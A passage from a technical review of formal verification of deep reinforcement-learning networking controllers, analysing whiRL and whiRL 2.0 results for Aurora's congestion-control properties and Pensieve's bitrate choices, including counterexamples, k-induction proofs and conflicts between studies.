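For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues wrote two liveness properties about a link in excellent condition. (Two further properties concern heavy packet loss.) Both use the same definition of excellent, which applies to all ten sets of measurements in the window:

- every latency gradient lies between −0.01 and 0.01
- every latency ratio lies between 1.00 and 1.01
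- every sending ratio is exactly 1

A history that meets these conditions is called clear below. The two properties differ only in what they demand of the output:

| | Property 1 | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On a clear link, the sender must eventually | change its rate | raise its rate |
| A loop of clear states breaks the property if every output is | exactly 0 | 0 or negative |
| Result | no violation for any *k* up to 10 | violated at *k* = 2 |

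Every state could be an initial state, so whiRL only had to find a loop, not a path leading to it. The search for a two-state loop was also small, with four unknowns even though two copies of the network have 60 inputs in total. Such a loop alternates between two sets of measurements, and each set has two free numbers when the sending ratio is fixed at 1. The queries for both properties took seconds.

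In the counterexample to property 2, the link stays in excellent condition, but the policy repeatedly lowers its sending rate until it reaches the lowest value the sender allows, and the rate remains there. Because a run can repeat the same loop, the property is also violated for every larger *k*.

### Why a sender could keep slowing down

A slow sender on an idle link receives very little information. If the link can carry 6 megabits per second and the sender uses 3, no queue forms, the delay stays at its minimum, and every packet arrives. If the sender drops to 1 megabit per second, the measurements stay the same because they don't include the sending rate. A policy that responds to these measurements by slowing down will receive them again at the next step, and its low rate helps keep the link clear. With Custard, a falling rate would change the input at every step, so no state could repeat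 before the rate reached its minimum.

The loop therefore requires nothing unusual of the environment, only that an idle link stay idle. This makes the counterexample credible even though whiRL's transition relation does not constrain the three newest measurements. Eliyahu and colleagues add that the output determines the sending rate stored in the newest set, but none of the three measurements is a sending rate, so this adds no constraint.

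The loop may be spurious, because the transition relation does not connect the latency gradient with the latency ratio. A constant gradient of 0.01, for example, would be impossible in such a loop, since delay cannot keep growing by 10 milliseconds per second and stay within 1% of its minimum. On a path with a delay of 50 milliseconds, it would exceed that margin after a twentieth of a second. Eliyahu and colleagues describe their loop in words and do not give its values.

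The result for property 1 limits how the policy can behave on steady histories, in which all ten sets of measurements are the same. Each steady history is described by one gradient and one latency ratio, so together they fill a small rectangle. A steady history can follow itself, so an output of exactly 0 for any of them would create a loop that breaks property 1. whiRL found no such loop, so the output is never 0 in the rectangle. Because a ReLU network is continuous, its output cannot change sign without passing through 0. The output must therefore have the same sign in the whole rectangle, which means the policy either speeds up on every steady clear history or slows down on every one.

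The loop that whiRL found determines which of the two applies. According to the general formula, *k* = 2 means a state that follows itself, which is a steady history. The policy then slows down on all steady clear histories, including the perfect one, which has a gradient of 0 and both ratios at 1 in every position. Any idle link without noise produces that history, so the violation could not be dismissed as spurious. However, the description of the Aurora queries also allows loops that alternate between two sets of measurements. If the solver returned one of those, the policy might still speed up when the measurements are steady. Feeding the perfect history to the network once and checking the sign of the output would show which case applies, without a solver.

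Tests of the original Aurora make it unlikely that it has a general tendency to slow down. In one test, Jay and colleagues ran it for two minutes at a time on an emulated link whose capacity changed every five seconds to a random value between 16 and 32 megabits per second. Aurora's throughput nearly matched that of BBR, a hand-designed protocol from Google, with much lower delay. *Fair-Aurora* reports that Aurora used 93% of a link with changing capacity, which requires a sender to speed up whenever capacity becomes free.

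The tests and the counterexample need not contradict each other. whiRL checked a network that had been retrained with ReLUs instead of the original activation functions, and the two networks may behave differently on histories that show no congestion, even though their rewards were similar. The test link was also noisier than the query allowed. Its base delay was 32 milliseconds, so a latency ratio of 1.01 allows only 0.32 milliseconds of extra delay, and the emulator added about one millisecond of noise. Many of the histories in the test would therefore have fallen outside the range that whiRL examined.

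Histories with no packet loss may also have been rare in training. The simulator gave each link a random loss rate between 0 and 5%, unrelated to congestion. At 2.5%, a series of 100 packets arrives complete only about 8% of the time. A policy could therefore have earned a good average reward without learning the right response to ten steps in a row without loss, which is common on a good wired connection. This is a conjecture that nobody appears to have tested. The starting rates in training do not explain the fault. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives them as 30% to 150% of the link's capacity, so many runs must have begun with room to speed up.

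### What the two requirements let through

Property 1 is a weak safeguard against a sender that gets stuck, because it forbids only an output of exactly 0. A network that always returns −1 satisfies it, even though its rate halves every 29 decisions. So does a network that always returns one billionth, whose rate barely changes. The Aurora network that whiRL checked passed property 1 and still drove its rate down to the minimum. The 2019 result for Custard has the same weakness, because it too ruled out only an unchanged rate.

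Property 2 is better, but it requires only one positive output in each loop, and that output can be arbitrarily small. A policy that alternates between +0.1 and −2 on a clear link satisfies the property because every second output is positive. Yet each pair of decisions multiplies the rate by 1.0025/1.05, or about 0.955, so the rate halves every 30 decisions. A policy that always returns 0.001 also passes, although it takes almost 28,000 decisions to double its rate. A stricter version could require an output of at least 1 on every clear history. That is still a linear constraint, so Marabou could handle it, but the designer would have to justify choosing 1.

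Property 2 also sets no upper limit on the sending rate, so a sender that never stops accelerating satisfies it for as long as the link stays clear. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this opposite fault. Its case study adds hand-written constraints to Aurora's training to keep it from raising its rate continuously and becoming a "bandwidth hog" that leaves too little for others on the same link. Speeding up when the link is clear is therefore only part of what an operator wants, but the two aims are compatible, since a policy can interrupt a long series of increases and still raise its rate at some point in every loop.

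Both properties also stop applying once a single packet is lost. If 999 of 1,000 packets arrive, the sending ratio is about 1.001 and the history no longer counts as clear, though most engineers would still expect the sender to speed up. Widening the ranges would cover such cases, and could add violations of property 2 but not remove any.

### A later proof of the opposite

Amir and colleagues returned to Aurora with whiRL 2.0. Their property 1, which is whiRL's property 2, requires the sender to eventually raise its rate if excellent conditions persist. They report that they proved it by *k*-induction for runs of any length, with *k* = 2 and within a few seconds. They state that they used the property as formulated in the whiRL paper.

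These two results cannot both be true of the same network and query, since a loop without a good state makes every *k*-induction query SAT. Amir and colleagues do not mention the conflict. They write that whiRL could not verify the property, but whiRL had reported a violation. Elsewhere they credit the whiRL paper with refuting a stricter safety property, under which the sender must not slow down even once on an uncongested link. That property is not among the four Aurora properties in that paper, so they may have read the counterexample as a single wrong decision. But Eliyahu and colleagues describe a sending rate that keeps falling until it reaches its minimum.

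A difference in the ranges is one possible explanation. In their formulas, Amir and colleagues allow gradients between −ε and ε and latency ratios between 1 and 1 + ε, without giving a value for ε. If ε was smaller than 0.01, some of the histories in whiRL's query would have fallen outside these ranges. But the perfect history is within them for every ε. If whiRL's loop was steady, the policy also slows down on the perfect history, and no choice of ε could remove the violation.

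More likely, the two studies checked different networks. Amir and colleagues' network has one hidden layer instead of the original two. They also trained several Aurora networks that reached similar rewards but behaved quite differently under unfamiliar conditions, although they tested this under heavy loss, not on clear links. The continuity argument shows that a network that passes property 1 can behave in only two ways on steady clear histories, and two training runs could plausibly produce networks that differ in this respect. The proof would then be correct for one network and the violation for the other. An error in one of the encodings is also possible. Both teams published their code, so running the same query on both networks should settle the question.

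If the proof is correct, the network of Amir and colleagues raises the rate in at least one of any two successive decisions on a clear link. It must also raise the rate on every steady clear history, because such a state can follow itself and would otherwise produce two bad decisions in a row. Any remaining mistakes must occur on histories that fluctuate within the permitted ranges. whiRL's property 1 also holds for this network, for runs of any length, since a rate that eventually rises also eventually changes. Amir and colleagues do not report a separate result for that property.

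The remaining mistakes were examined with whiRL 2.0's binary search, which looks for the largest single rate cut the policy can make on a clear link. Starting from an output of −1,000 and stopping at a precision of 0.01, the search takes 17 queries after the initial one. It yields a value that the network provably never returns or goes below on a clear history.

The search finished within seconds, but Amir and colleagues do not give the limit they found. If it were −2, for instance, no single decision could cut the rate by more than 4.8%. Such a limit rules out a sudden collapse on a clear link, but not a slow one. Even combined with the proof that every second decision is an increase, it would permit the alternation between +0.1 and −2, because neither result sets a minimum size for the increases.

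## Aurora under heavy packet loss: failing to slow down at once

A router stores packets in a buffer when they arrive faster than it can forward them. If the buffer is deep, a sender that exceeds the link's capacity first causes growing delay, and packets are lost only once the buffer is full. A shallow buffer fills almost immediately, so the router drops the excess packets while delay stays close to its minimum. Loss is then the only sign that the sender is too fast. The remaining two Aurora properties in Eliyahu and colleagues' paper concern this shallow-buffer case.

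Loss counts as heavy here when the sending ratio is at least 2, so at least half the packets are lost. A sending ratio of *r* means that a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of the packets is lost, so a ratio of 4 means 75% loss and a ratio of 8 means 87.5%. If a sender has the link to itself and loses packets only through congestion, *r* is also its sending rate divided by the link's capacity, so a ratio of 2 means that it sends twice as fast as the link can carry.

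### Two requirements for the same histories

Both properties apply when all ten sets of measurements in the window meet these conditions:

- the latency gradient lies between −0.01 and 0.01
- the latency ratio lies between 1.00 and 1.01
- the sending ratio is 2 or more, with no upper limit

Such a history is "lossy" in what follows. The properties differ in how soon the sender has to react:

| | Property 3 | Property 4 |
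|---|---|---|
| Type | safety | liveness |
| On a lossy history, the sender must | lower its rate at the next decision | eventually lower its rate |
| What breaks the property | one output of 0 or more | a loop of lossy states in which every output is 0 or more |
| Result | violated at *k* = 1 | no violation up to *k* = 8, no answer for *k* = 9 and 10 |

The latency condition is strict, allowing only half a millisecond of added delay on a 50-millisecond path. A 1,500-byte packet takes two milliseconds to leave a 6-megabit-per-second link, so a single waiting packet would exceed the limit. At 100 megabits per second, about four packets could wait. A deep buffer can also produce a lossy history if other traffic filled it before the sender started, because the latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest this sender has seen.

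Neither property applies at the moment a link's capacity collapses. The window still contains measurements from before the collapse, and it takes ten decisions for all the measurements in it to show heavy loss, which is half a second with 50-millisecond steps.

Aurora probably saw few lossy histories in training. Its starting rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity, which gives a sending ratio of about 1.6 even with the highest random loss. The policy would have reached a ratio of 2 only by speeding up further. The reward from *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* does favour slowing down in that case. On the earlier example link of 500 packets per second, sending at twice the capacity lowers the reward from 4,950 to 3,950 per step, if throughput counts only the packets that arrive. On the slowest training links, at about 100 packets per second, it lowers the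 reward from 950 to −50.

When loss is heavy, slowing down is the safer choice for everyone else on the link, although the loss need not come from congestion. If a faulty radio link destroys half of all packets at any sending rate, slowing down only reduces the number that arrive, and the reward favours sending faster. A steady history of heavy loss gives Aurora the same inputs whether the cause is congestion or a faulty link, because the inputs do not include the sending rate. But random loss of 50% is rare, and it is ten times the maximum used in Aurora's training.

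### A wrong decision, but no endless series of them

The counterexample to property 3 is a single state in which the window shows high and fluctuating loss and the network returns 0, so the sender keeps its rate. This may not be the worst case, because 0 is the lowest output that counts as a violation and solvers often return values at the edge of what a query allows. Similar histories may well produce a positive output, which would raise the rate. A query for the highest possible output on a lossy history would settle this, but Eliyahu and colleagues do not report one.

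whiRL nevertheless found no violation of property 4 in any search that finished. These searches covered the shortest possible violation, a constant lossy history, so the network returns a negative output on every such history. The counterexample to property 3 must therefore contain measurements that vary, which matches the description of fluctuating loss.

A made-up policy shows how property 3 can fail while property 4 holds. Its window contains only two sending ratios, an older one *r*₁ and a newer one *r*₂, and its output is *r*₁ − *r*₂ − 1. If the ratio is constant, the output is −1 and the sender slows down. If the ratio has just fallen from 4 to 2, the output is 1 and the sender speeds up, although half its packets are still being lost. This breaks property 3. But in any loop the ratio returns to its starting value, so its rises and falls cancel out and the outputs average −1. At least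 one output must therefore be negative, so no loop can break property 4. The policy fails property 3 because it treats falling loss as a recovery. Aurora's network may do something similar, but Eliyahu and colleagues do not list the measurements in their counterexample.

The counterexample is believable if real traffic can produce its fluctuations. An output of 1 or −1 changes Aurora's sending rate by only about 2.5%, so on a link of fixed capacity its sending ratio cannot jump from 2 to 4 in one step. Other senders can cause such jumps by starting or stopping, because this changes the capacity left for Aurora. The query does not require the history to be one that the policy's last ten decisions could have helped produce.

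The two failures would affect someone using the link very differently. Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 packets per second over a link that carries 500. If it holds its rate for one extra step of 50 milliseconds, it loses about 25 more packets. That hardly matters, because even a sender that reacts correctly with an output of −1 needs about 1.5 seconds to halve its rate. If the sender violated property 4, it would lose 500 packets every second for as long as the situation lasted. Other users of the link would lose packets too, and behaving well would not get them a fair share.

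Like property 2, property 4 requires only one correct decision, however small, in each loop, so a sender can satisfy it and still be wrong most of the time.

### What each additional copy costs

The queries for property 4 are the clearest record of how the solver's work grows with *k*. Eliyahu and colleagues ran them on a single thread of a 2.5-gigahertz server processor and stopped each one after 24 hours:

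| *k* | Hidden neurons in the query | Time for property 4 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | up to 144 | seconds |
| 4 to 6 | 192 to 288 | minutes |
| 7 and 8 | 336 and 384 | hours |
| 9 and 10 | 432 and 480 | no answer within 24 hours |

The running time rose from seconds to hours as the number of copies grew from three to seven. If that is roughly a thousandfold increase, each additional copy multiplied the time by five or six. Eliyahu and colleagues note that Marabou can divide a query among several processors. But at this rate of growth, sixteen processors would allow one or two more copies at best.

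The number of copies is only part of the explanation. Property 1, about a link in excellent condition, uses the same network, and whiRL checked it up to *k* = 10 within seconds. In that property the sending ratio is fixed at 1 and the other measurements can hardly vary, so most neurons probably stay on one side of zero and the solver has few cases to consider. In property 4 the sending ratio can take any value of 2 or more, so many more neurons can fall on either side of zero, and every additional copy multiplies the cases.

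The answers for *k* = 9 and 10 are missing, so this network may or may not have a loop that needs nine or ten different sets of measurements.

Even a complete search for loops would miss one plausible failure, in which a sender keeps speeding up on a congested link of fixed capacity. Its sending ratio rises with every step, for example from 2 to 2.05 to 2.10, so no state recurs and there is no loop. The result for constant histories offers some reassurance, because a sender that reaches a maximum rate and stays there soon has a constant history, and then slows down. But it may cause heavy loss for a long time before that.

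### A proof for runs of any length

Amir and colleagues closed both gaps for the network they checked. They proved the requirement, their property 2, by *k*-induction with *k* = 5, using the same limit of 2 on the sending ratio. At least one of any five successive decisions on lossy histories must therefore lower the rate, for as long as the system runs. This rules out loops of every length and the sender that accelerates without repeating a state.

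The proof gave a much stronger result than whiRL's loop query with five copies, but it took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer, whereas the loop query had taken minutes. The machines differ, but so do the sizes of the queries. A loop of five states repeats at most five sets of measurements, which gives 15 unknown numbers. A *k*-induction query has no loop, so its five overlapping windows contain 14 different sets, or 42 unknowns.

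Success at *k* = 5 was not guaranteed. The invented policy above also satisfies property 4, but *k*-induction could never prove it, because its sending ratio can start at any value and fall by 1 at every step, so the wait for a cut can be arbitrarily long. If the ratio had an upper limit of 5, the longest descent would be 5, 4, 3, 2, which gives three outputs of 0 in a row. A query with *k* = 3 would then be SAT and one with *k* = 4 UNSAT. The Aurora network's wait for a cut is also limited, even though its sending ratio is unbounded. If Amir and colleagues raised *k* one step at a time, as their tool does by default, they presumably reached 5 because the model allows four successive decisions without a cut.

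Unlike the proof for the uncongested link, this one does not conflict with the earlier results. It does not complete them either, because the two studies appear to have checked different networks. For whiRL's network, loops beyond *k* = 8 remain unchecked, although a bounded liveness query at *k* = 5 could have given the same kind of proof.

The proved property sets no minimum size for the cut. Four outputs of 2 followed by one of −0.1 would satisfy it, and the sending rate would still rise by 21% every five decisions. At that pace it would double after about 18 decisions, or just under a second, while at least half the packets are lost.

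### When the policy does slow down

Since property 3 fails, Amir and colleagues looked for the lossy histories after which Aurora is certain to lower its sending rate at the next decision. The user chooses an upper limit *P* for the sending ratio, and whiRL 2.0 finds a lower limit *L* by binary search. If all ten ratios lie between *L* and *P*, the network provably lowers the rate. Each query checks whether an output of 0 or more is possible for a given lower limit. The search takes seconds and stops when the remaining gap is at most 1.

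Suppose that a network fails only when the highest ratio in its window is at least twice the lowest, and that *P* is 10. The search starts with the range from 1 to 10 and tests its midpoint, 5.5. The result is UNSAT, because 10 is less than twice 5.5. The next midpoints, 3.25, 4.375 and 4.9375, all give SAT, and the search stops. It returns 5.5, slightly above the true limit of 5. The user then knows that the sender slows down at once if it loses between 82% and 90% of its packets at every step in the window.

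Amir and colleagues found the factor of two by running the search on each of the Aurora networks they had trained to similar rewards. In some networks, the highest sending ratio in every counterexample was at least twice the lowest, whatever the absolute values. These networks cut their rate under steady loss, however heavy, but could fail to do so when loss swung between, for example, 50% and 75%. This fits the violation of property 3 that whiRL had found in its own network.

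In other networks, only the absolute values of the sending ratios mattered. These networks always lowered the rate when all the ratios lay between 1 and some value *M*, but not always when the upper limit was slightly higher. A ratio of 1 means no loss, so if the range does start at 1, such a network would also slow down on a perfect link, which is the fault that whiRL found under property 2. The lower limit may be a mistake, since the slides for the paper by Amir and colleagues start the same search at 2. The paper does not discuss this.

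*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) used a larger experiment to measure how much such differences between networks matter in simulation. It selected 16 agents with high rewards under training conditions from more than 100 trained Aurora agents. Only seven of the 16 could handle links with small buffers and starting rates of up to eight times the capacity.

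The study also used Marabou to find the weak agents without specifying what a good decision would be. It joined two agents into one network with a shared input and checked how far their outputs could differ under the new conditions. The method assumes that agents that have learned the task will agree, while the others will make different mistakes. Repeatedly discarding the agents that disagreed most with the rest removed all nine that had failed in simulation, but also four of the seven good ones. The Aurora part of the study needed 24,000 queries, all but 12 of which finished within the 12-hour limit.

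## Pensieve: a video that stays at the lowest bitrate

Aurora runs on the computer that sends data, while Pensieve runs on the receiving end, in the video player. A streaming service cuts each video into short pieces called chunks and stores every chunk at several bitrates. The bitrate is the number of bits per second of video, so a higher one gives a sharper picture and a larger file. The player downloads chunks into a buffer and plays them from there. If the buffer empties before the next chunk arrives, the picture freezes, which is called a stall or rebuffering. Pensieve is an adaptive bitrate algorithm, which means it chooses the bitrate of each chunk just before the player requests it.

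*Karma* (2023), a later bitrate controller compared with Pensieve, uses Pensieve's test set-up: a video of 48 chunks, each about four seconds long, and a buffer with room for 60 seconds. There are six bitrates. The sizes below are bitrate times four seconds, and real chunks vary around them:

| Bitrate (kilobits per second) | Picture | Size of a chunk (megabits) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240p | 1.2 |
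| 750 | 360p | 3.0 |
| 1,200 | 480p | 4.8 |
| 1,850 | 720p | 7.4 |
| 2,850 | 1080p | 11.4 |
| 4,300 | 1440p | 17.2 |

*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses Pensieve's six bitrates and a reward with the same three components.

### Inputs and reward

Pensieve's 25 inputs are:

- the bitrate of the last chunk (one number)
- the seconds of video in the buffer (one)
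- the throughput during each of the last eight downloads (eight)
- the time each of those downloads took (eight)
- the size of the next chunk at each bitrate (six)
- the number of chunks still to come (one)

Unlike Aurora, the policy therefore receives its own last choice as an input.

The reward for a chunk depends on its bitrate *q*, the bitrate *p* of the chunk before it, and the length *s* of any stall. In the linear version used by Mao and colleagues, with bitrates in megabits per second and *s* in seconds, it is

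*r* = *q* − |*q* − *p*| − 4.3 · *s*

The video stalls if the buffer runs out before the next chunk has downloaded. *Reinforcement Learning -based Adaptation and Scheduling Methods for Multi-source DASH* (2023) gives the stall's length as max(0, *d* − *B*), where *d* is the download time and *B* is the number of seconds of video in the buffer when the download starts. With four seconds in the buffer, a 4,300 kbps chunk on a 4 Mbps link takes 4.3 seconds to download, and the resulting 0.3-second stall lowers the score by about 1.3 points. A one-second stall cancels the maximum reward for a chunk at the top bitrate.

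The switching penalty affects increases and cuts in bitrate differently. When the bitrate rises from *p* to *q* without a stall, the reward for that chunk is *q* − (*q* − *p*) = *p*, the same as if the bitrate had not changed. The reward increases only from the second chunk at the new bitrate. A cut immediately lowers the reward by twice the size of the cut.

### Throughput times download time

A chunk's size equals its download throughput multiplied by its download time. Marabou cannot enforce this constraint in a query that leaves both throughput and download time free, because the constraint is then nonlinear.

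Without the constraint, the solver could return a counterexample that describes an impossible download. For example, a 17.2-megabit chunk that arrives in two seconds implies a throughput of 8.6 megabits per second, but the solver could combine the two seconds with a throughput of 0.5 megabits per second. The policy might then choose a low bitrate because of the false throughput.

Kazak and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the eight download times in each query. They limited the throughputs to a range realistic for those times and repeated the query for 160 different download histories. A query took about 40 seconds on average, so checking each requirement took roughly 100 minutes on a laptop.

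This method works for finding violations, since one is enough, but it would be a poor basis for a proof. If each of the eight download times could take just ten values, there would be 100 million histories, so 160 is a tiny sample. The UNSAT answers that Eliyahu and colleagues report for Pensieve likewise cover only the values they fixed. They recommend that designers who want a verifiable controller avoid giving it inputs that depend on each other in this way.

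### Two single decisions

The 2019 study tested the policy in two situations where the right choice seemed obvious:

- Property A: one chunk is left, the buffer is quite full, and all recent chunks had the highest bitrate and arrived in less than four seconds. The policy should choose the highest bitrate.
- Property B: the buffer holds less than four seconds, and all recent chunks had the lowest bitrate and took more than four seconds. The policy should choose the lowest bitrate.

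Both properties failed, and each counterexample consists of a single decision. In 55 of the counterexamples to property A, the policy dropped from the highest bitrate straight to the lowest. If each query returned at most one counterexample, this happened in at least a third of the 160 queries.

These 55 cases are hard to defend. A 4,300 kbps chunk needs a link of at least 4.3 megabits per second to arrive within four seconds, and all eight recent downloads met that standard. The study does not define "quite full", but with 30 seconds in the buffer, the last chunk could stall only if the link dropped below about 0.57 megabits per second. Staying at 4,300 kbps earns 4.3 points, while falling to 300 kbps earns 0.3 − 4.0 = −3.7, and no later reward can make up the difference because this is the last chunk. The practical damage is small, though, because only the last four seconds play in poor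 quality.

The result for property B matters less. A player that requests each chunk as soon as the previous one arrives still has that whole chunk in its buffer, so it always has at least four seconds of video left when it makes a decision. Read strictly, property B describes states that such a player cannot reach. The policy may behave just as badly at exactly four seconds, but the query does not show this.

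If it does, the mistake greatly lowers the reward. On a link of 0.25 megabits per second, a 300 kbps chunk takes 4.8 seconds to download and a 750 kbps chunk takes 12. With four seconds of video in the buffer, the first stalls playback for 0.8 seconds and the second for eight. If the previous chunk was at 300 kbps, the rewards are about −3.1 and −34.1.

### Whole short videos

A whole video at the lowest bitrate matters much more to a viewer than a single low-quality chunk, so in 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues examined complete videos. The number of remaining chunks keeps falling, so the system cannot loop. They therefore used bounded liveness properties, which require the quality to improve before the video ends. Requiring only that it improve eventually would not be enough, because the video could end first.

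A run starts when the player has downloaded one chunk at the default bitrate of 750 kbps. The rest of the history is still empty and contains zeros. The two properties then make these demands:

| | Property 1: good conditions | Property 2: poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds in the buffer at each decision | at least 4 | exactly 4 |
| Chunks downloaded so far | each took less than 4 seconds | each took more than 4 seconds |
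| A run breaks the property if every choice is | the lowest bitrate | any higher bitrate |
| Result for *k* = 2 to 8 | violated at every *k* | no violation |

For each *k*, the counterexample to property 1 is a video of 4(*k* + 1) seconds, so the videos last between 12 and 36 seconds. The player downloads every chunk except the first at 300 kbps.

The queries took a few seconds for *k* = 2 and about an hour for *k* = 8. That is surprisingly fast, since eight copies of Pensieve's network have 3,072 neurons in total, while the Aurora query that took hours had at most 384. Much of the difference is probably because many of Pensieve's inputs are fixed early in a run, when most of the history is zero and the countdown and either the throughputs or the download times are known in advance.

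The transition relation updates the history, the countdown, the last bitrate and the size of the last chunk but, as described, not the buffer. In a real player, each chunk adds four seconds to the buffer, and the player uses up *d* seconds while downloading it, so under property 1 the buffer must grow with every chunk. At half a second per download, it would hold 28.5 seconds by the eighth decision. The query only requires the buffer to stay at or above four seconds, so a counterexample may contain a buffer level that contradicts its download times.

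Property 2 does not have this problem. If the buffer holds four seconds and the download takes longer, the buffer empties and the video stalls until the new chunk arrives, which brings the buffer back to exactly four seconds. The condition therefore describes a player that stalls during every download.

### Why property 2 can hold although B failed

Properties B and 2 both concern a slow link, but the policy violated only B. One reason is that B requires the right choice every time, while property 2 requires it only once per video. A policy that picks 4,300 kbps seven times and 300 kbps once satisfies property 2 for *k* = 8, even if the video freezes for minutes.

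More importantly, the two properties have no states in common. In property B, all recent chunks have the lowest bitrate, 300 kbps. A run that violates property 2 contains no such chunk, because it starts at 750 kbps and every later choice is above 300 kbps. So even if the policy always made the wrong choice in the states covered by B, it could not violate property 2 as a result.

The networks probably differed as well. The 2019 study used the model that Pensieve's designers released. For the 2021 study, Eliyahu and colleagues trained Pensieve themselves and made it take the highest-valued option instead of drawing one at random. Nobody seems to have checked property B on the 2021 network or property 2 on the released one.

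A search up to *k* = 8 covers videos of at most 36 seconds, whereas the usual test video lasts more than three minutes. The result does not extend to longer videos. Bounded liveness results normally do, since any longer run without a good state begins with a shorter run without one, but here each query covers a complete video and starts the countdown of remaining chunks at a different number. The runs that whiRL checked therefore do not include the first eight decisions of a 48-chunk video.

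### A proof about the highest bitrate

Amir and colleagues let the countdown input take any value, which covers videos of every length. They report proving property 2 by *k*-induction with *k* = 1, in about 20 minutes, under assumptions they call realistic.

The proof is narrower than the property's name suggests. The main text says the policy should lower the bitrate under poor conditions, but the formal definition in the appendix only requires it to give some other option a higher value than the 4,300 kbps option. A policy that chose 2,850 kbps would pass. At the slow end of the range the proof covers, the link carries 0.2 megabits per second, so an 11.4-megabit chunk encoded at 2,850 kbps would take 57 seconds to download. With four seconds of video in the buffer, playback would freeze for 53 seconds.

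The proof also assumes a narrow set of inputs. The last chunk had a bitrate of 750 kbps, and the buffer holds exactly four seconds of video. The eight download times in each history are equal, and their shared value ranges from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 111 histories. The proof does not cover a link whose speed varies from chunk to chunk, or a download time that falls between the steps, such as 4.05 seconds.

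With *k* = 1, the query contains one copy of the network and no transitions. It shows that the policy never chooses the highest bitrate in any of the states described, so no run can contain such a choice. This usefully rules out the worst mistake on a slow link, but it does not strengthen or replace the 2021 result, in which every bitrate above 300 kbps counted as wrong.

The difference has since been overlooked. As an example of a requirement that whiRL can check, Zangooei and colleagues say that a player with an almost empty buffer and low throughput should not choose 4.3 megabits per second. This example matches the later proof, not the 2021 definition. The output condition of a stronger version would have to require that 300 kbps receive the highest value. This version should be easy to try, because *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021) contains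 the code and the original experiments.

### When the lowest bitrate is right

Property 1 has a weak definition of good conditions. It counts a download as fast if the chunk takes less time to download than to play. This is a demanding standard for a 4,300 kbps chunk but not for a 300 kbps chunk, because downloading 1.2 megabits in just under four seconds requires a throughput of only about 0.3 megabits per second. On such a link, 300 kbps is the only bitrate the player can sustain without stalling.

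The following run breaks property 1 for *k* = 2. The first chunk, at 750 kbps, arrives in 3.9 seconds, so the link carries about 0.77 megabits per second. The policy chooses 300 kbps for the second chunk. The link slows to 0.31 megabits per second, so this chunk also takes 3.9 seconds. The buffer now holds 4.1 seconds, and the policy chooses 300 kbps again.

The second choice is correct. At this speed, a 750 kbps chunk would take 9.75 seconds to download and cause a 5.65-second stall. The reward would be about −24, compared with 0.3 for staying at 300 kbps. The first choice is also defensible, because another 750 kbps chunk would have arrived with only a tenth of a second to spare even if the link had kept its speed.

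Whether a counterexample shows a fault depends on how fast the chunks downloaded. To sustain 750 kbps, a link must deliver a 300 kbps chunk in 1.6 seconds or less. The limit is one second for 1,200 kbps and 0.28 seconds for 4,300 kbps. A policy that stays at the lowest bitrate while chunks arrive in a quarter of a second is clearly wasting bandwidth.

Eliyahu and colleagues write that, given the inputs in their counterexamples, higher resolutions "could and should have been selected". This suggests fast downloads, but they do not print the download times. If they fixed these times in advance, as the 2019 study did, they may well have chosen times far below the limit. If they fixed the throughputs instead, the solver could have returned a download time just under the limit. Their code is public, so anyone could rerun a query and check the times. Until someone does, the violation of property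 1 is weaker evidence of a fault than the 55 counterexamples to property A, whose conditions guarantee a fast link.

A better requirement would set a lower limit on the throughput. If every measured throughput is at least 1.5 megabits per second, a 750 kbps chunk downloads in at most two seconds, half the time the buffer lasts. Choosing 300 kbps for a whole video would then be unjustified unless the link was likely to collapse. Zangooei and colleagues need no such limit because they require that higher throughput never lead to a much lower bitrate.

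### Does the stall penalty explain it?

Pensieve's reward penalizes stalls heavily, and Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that this is why property 2 holds and property 1 fails. They suggest that a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth might help with property 1.

The reward formula allows a rough test. Suppose the link is so fast that no stall threatens, the first chunk had 750 kbps, and eight more chunks follow:

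| Choice for the rest of the video | Reward for the next chunk | Reward for each later chunk | Total for eight chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop to 300 kbps | −0.15 | 0.30 | 1.95 |
| stay at 750 kbps | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6.00 |
| jump to 4,300 kbps | 0.75 | 4.30 | 30.85 |

Dropping to 300 kbps is the worst choice both immediately and in the long run. There are no stalls, so the stall penalty does not affect these numbers. Changing the weight of the switching penalty would not make dropping the better choice either, because it earns less reward than staying at 750 kbps even with no switching penalty. The reward already provides a strong incentive to use the bandwidth of a fast link, so a policy that leaves it unused has failed to learn which choices are rewarded.

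The penalty matters when a stall is possible. For the next chunk alone, staying at 750 kbps earns 0.9 points more than dropping to 300 kbps, but a stall of 0.21 seconds cancels that advantage. With four seconds in the buffer, a stall of that length occurs if the link falls to about 0.71 megabits per second. Caution is reasonable when the last measured speed was 0.77 megabits per second. If it was 6, the link would have to lose almost nine-tenths of its speed to cause such a stall.

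The size of the penalty explains the violation on slow links, where the lowest bitrate is a sensible choice and the violation is not really a fault. This explanation is much less convincing for fast links. The policy might have learned to choose the lowest bitrate on slow links and continued to do so on fast ones, but then the cause is poor generalisation rather than the size of the penalty itself.

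The switching penalty may be part of the problem. Once a player has dropped to 300 kbps, moving up to any other bitrate earns 0.3 points for the next chunk, the same as staying. The policy has to learn from later rewards that moving up is better. No rewards follow the last chunk, so a player at 300 kbps gains nothing by moving up then, and loses points if the video stalls. The final decision in each counterexample to property 1 is therefore never a mistake under this reward. This could help explain why a policy stays at the lowest bitrate, but not why it drops there from 750 kbps, which immediately loses 0.9 points.

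Another possible cause is the length of the videos. A player with eight chunks left in a 48-chunk video has already downloaded 40 and has a full history, but in the nine-chunk video of the *k* = 8 query it has downloaded only one and its history is almost empty. If Pensieve trained only on videos of the usual length, it never encountered an almost empty history with so few chunks left, and its choices in that case may not be a good guide to its behavior on longer videos. Running the same eight-decision query with the countdown starting at 47 would test this. The fault would be confined to short clips if the violation disappeared, but if it remained, Pensieve could spend the first half-minute of an ordinary video at the lowest quality.

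## DeepRM: waiting with free resources, scheduling with none

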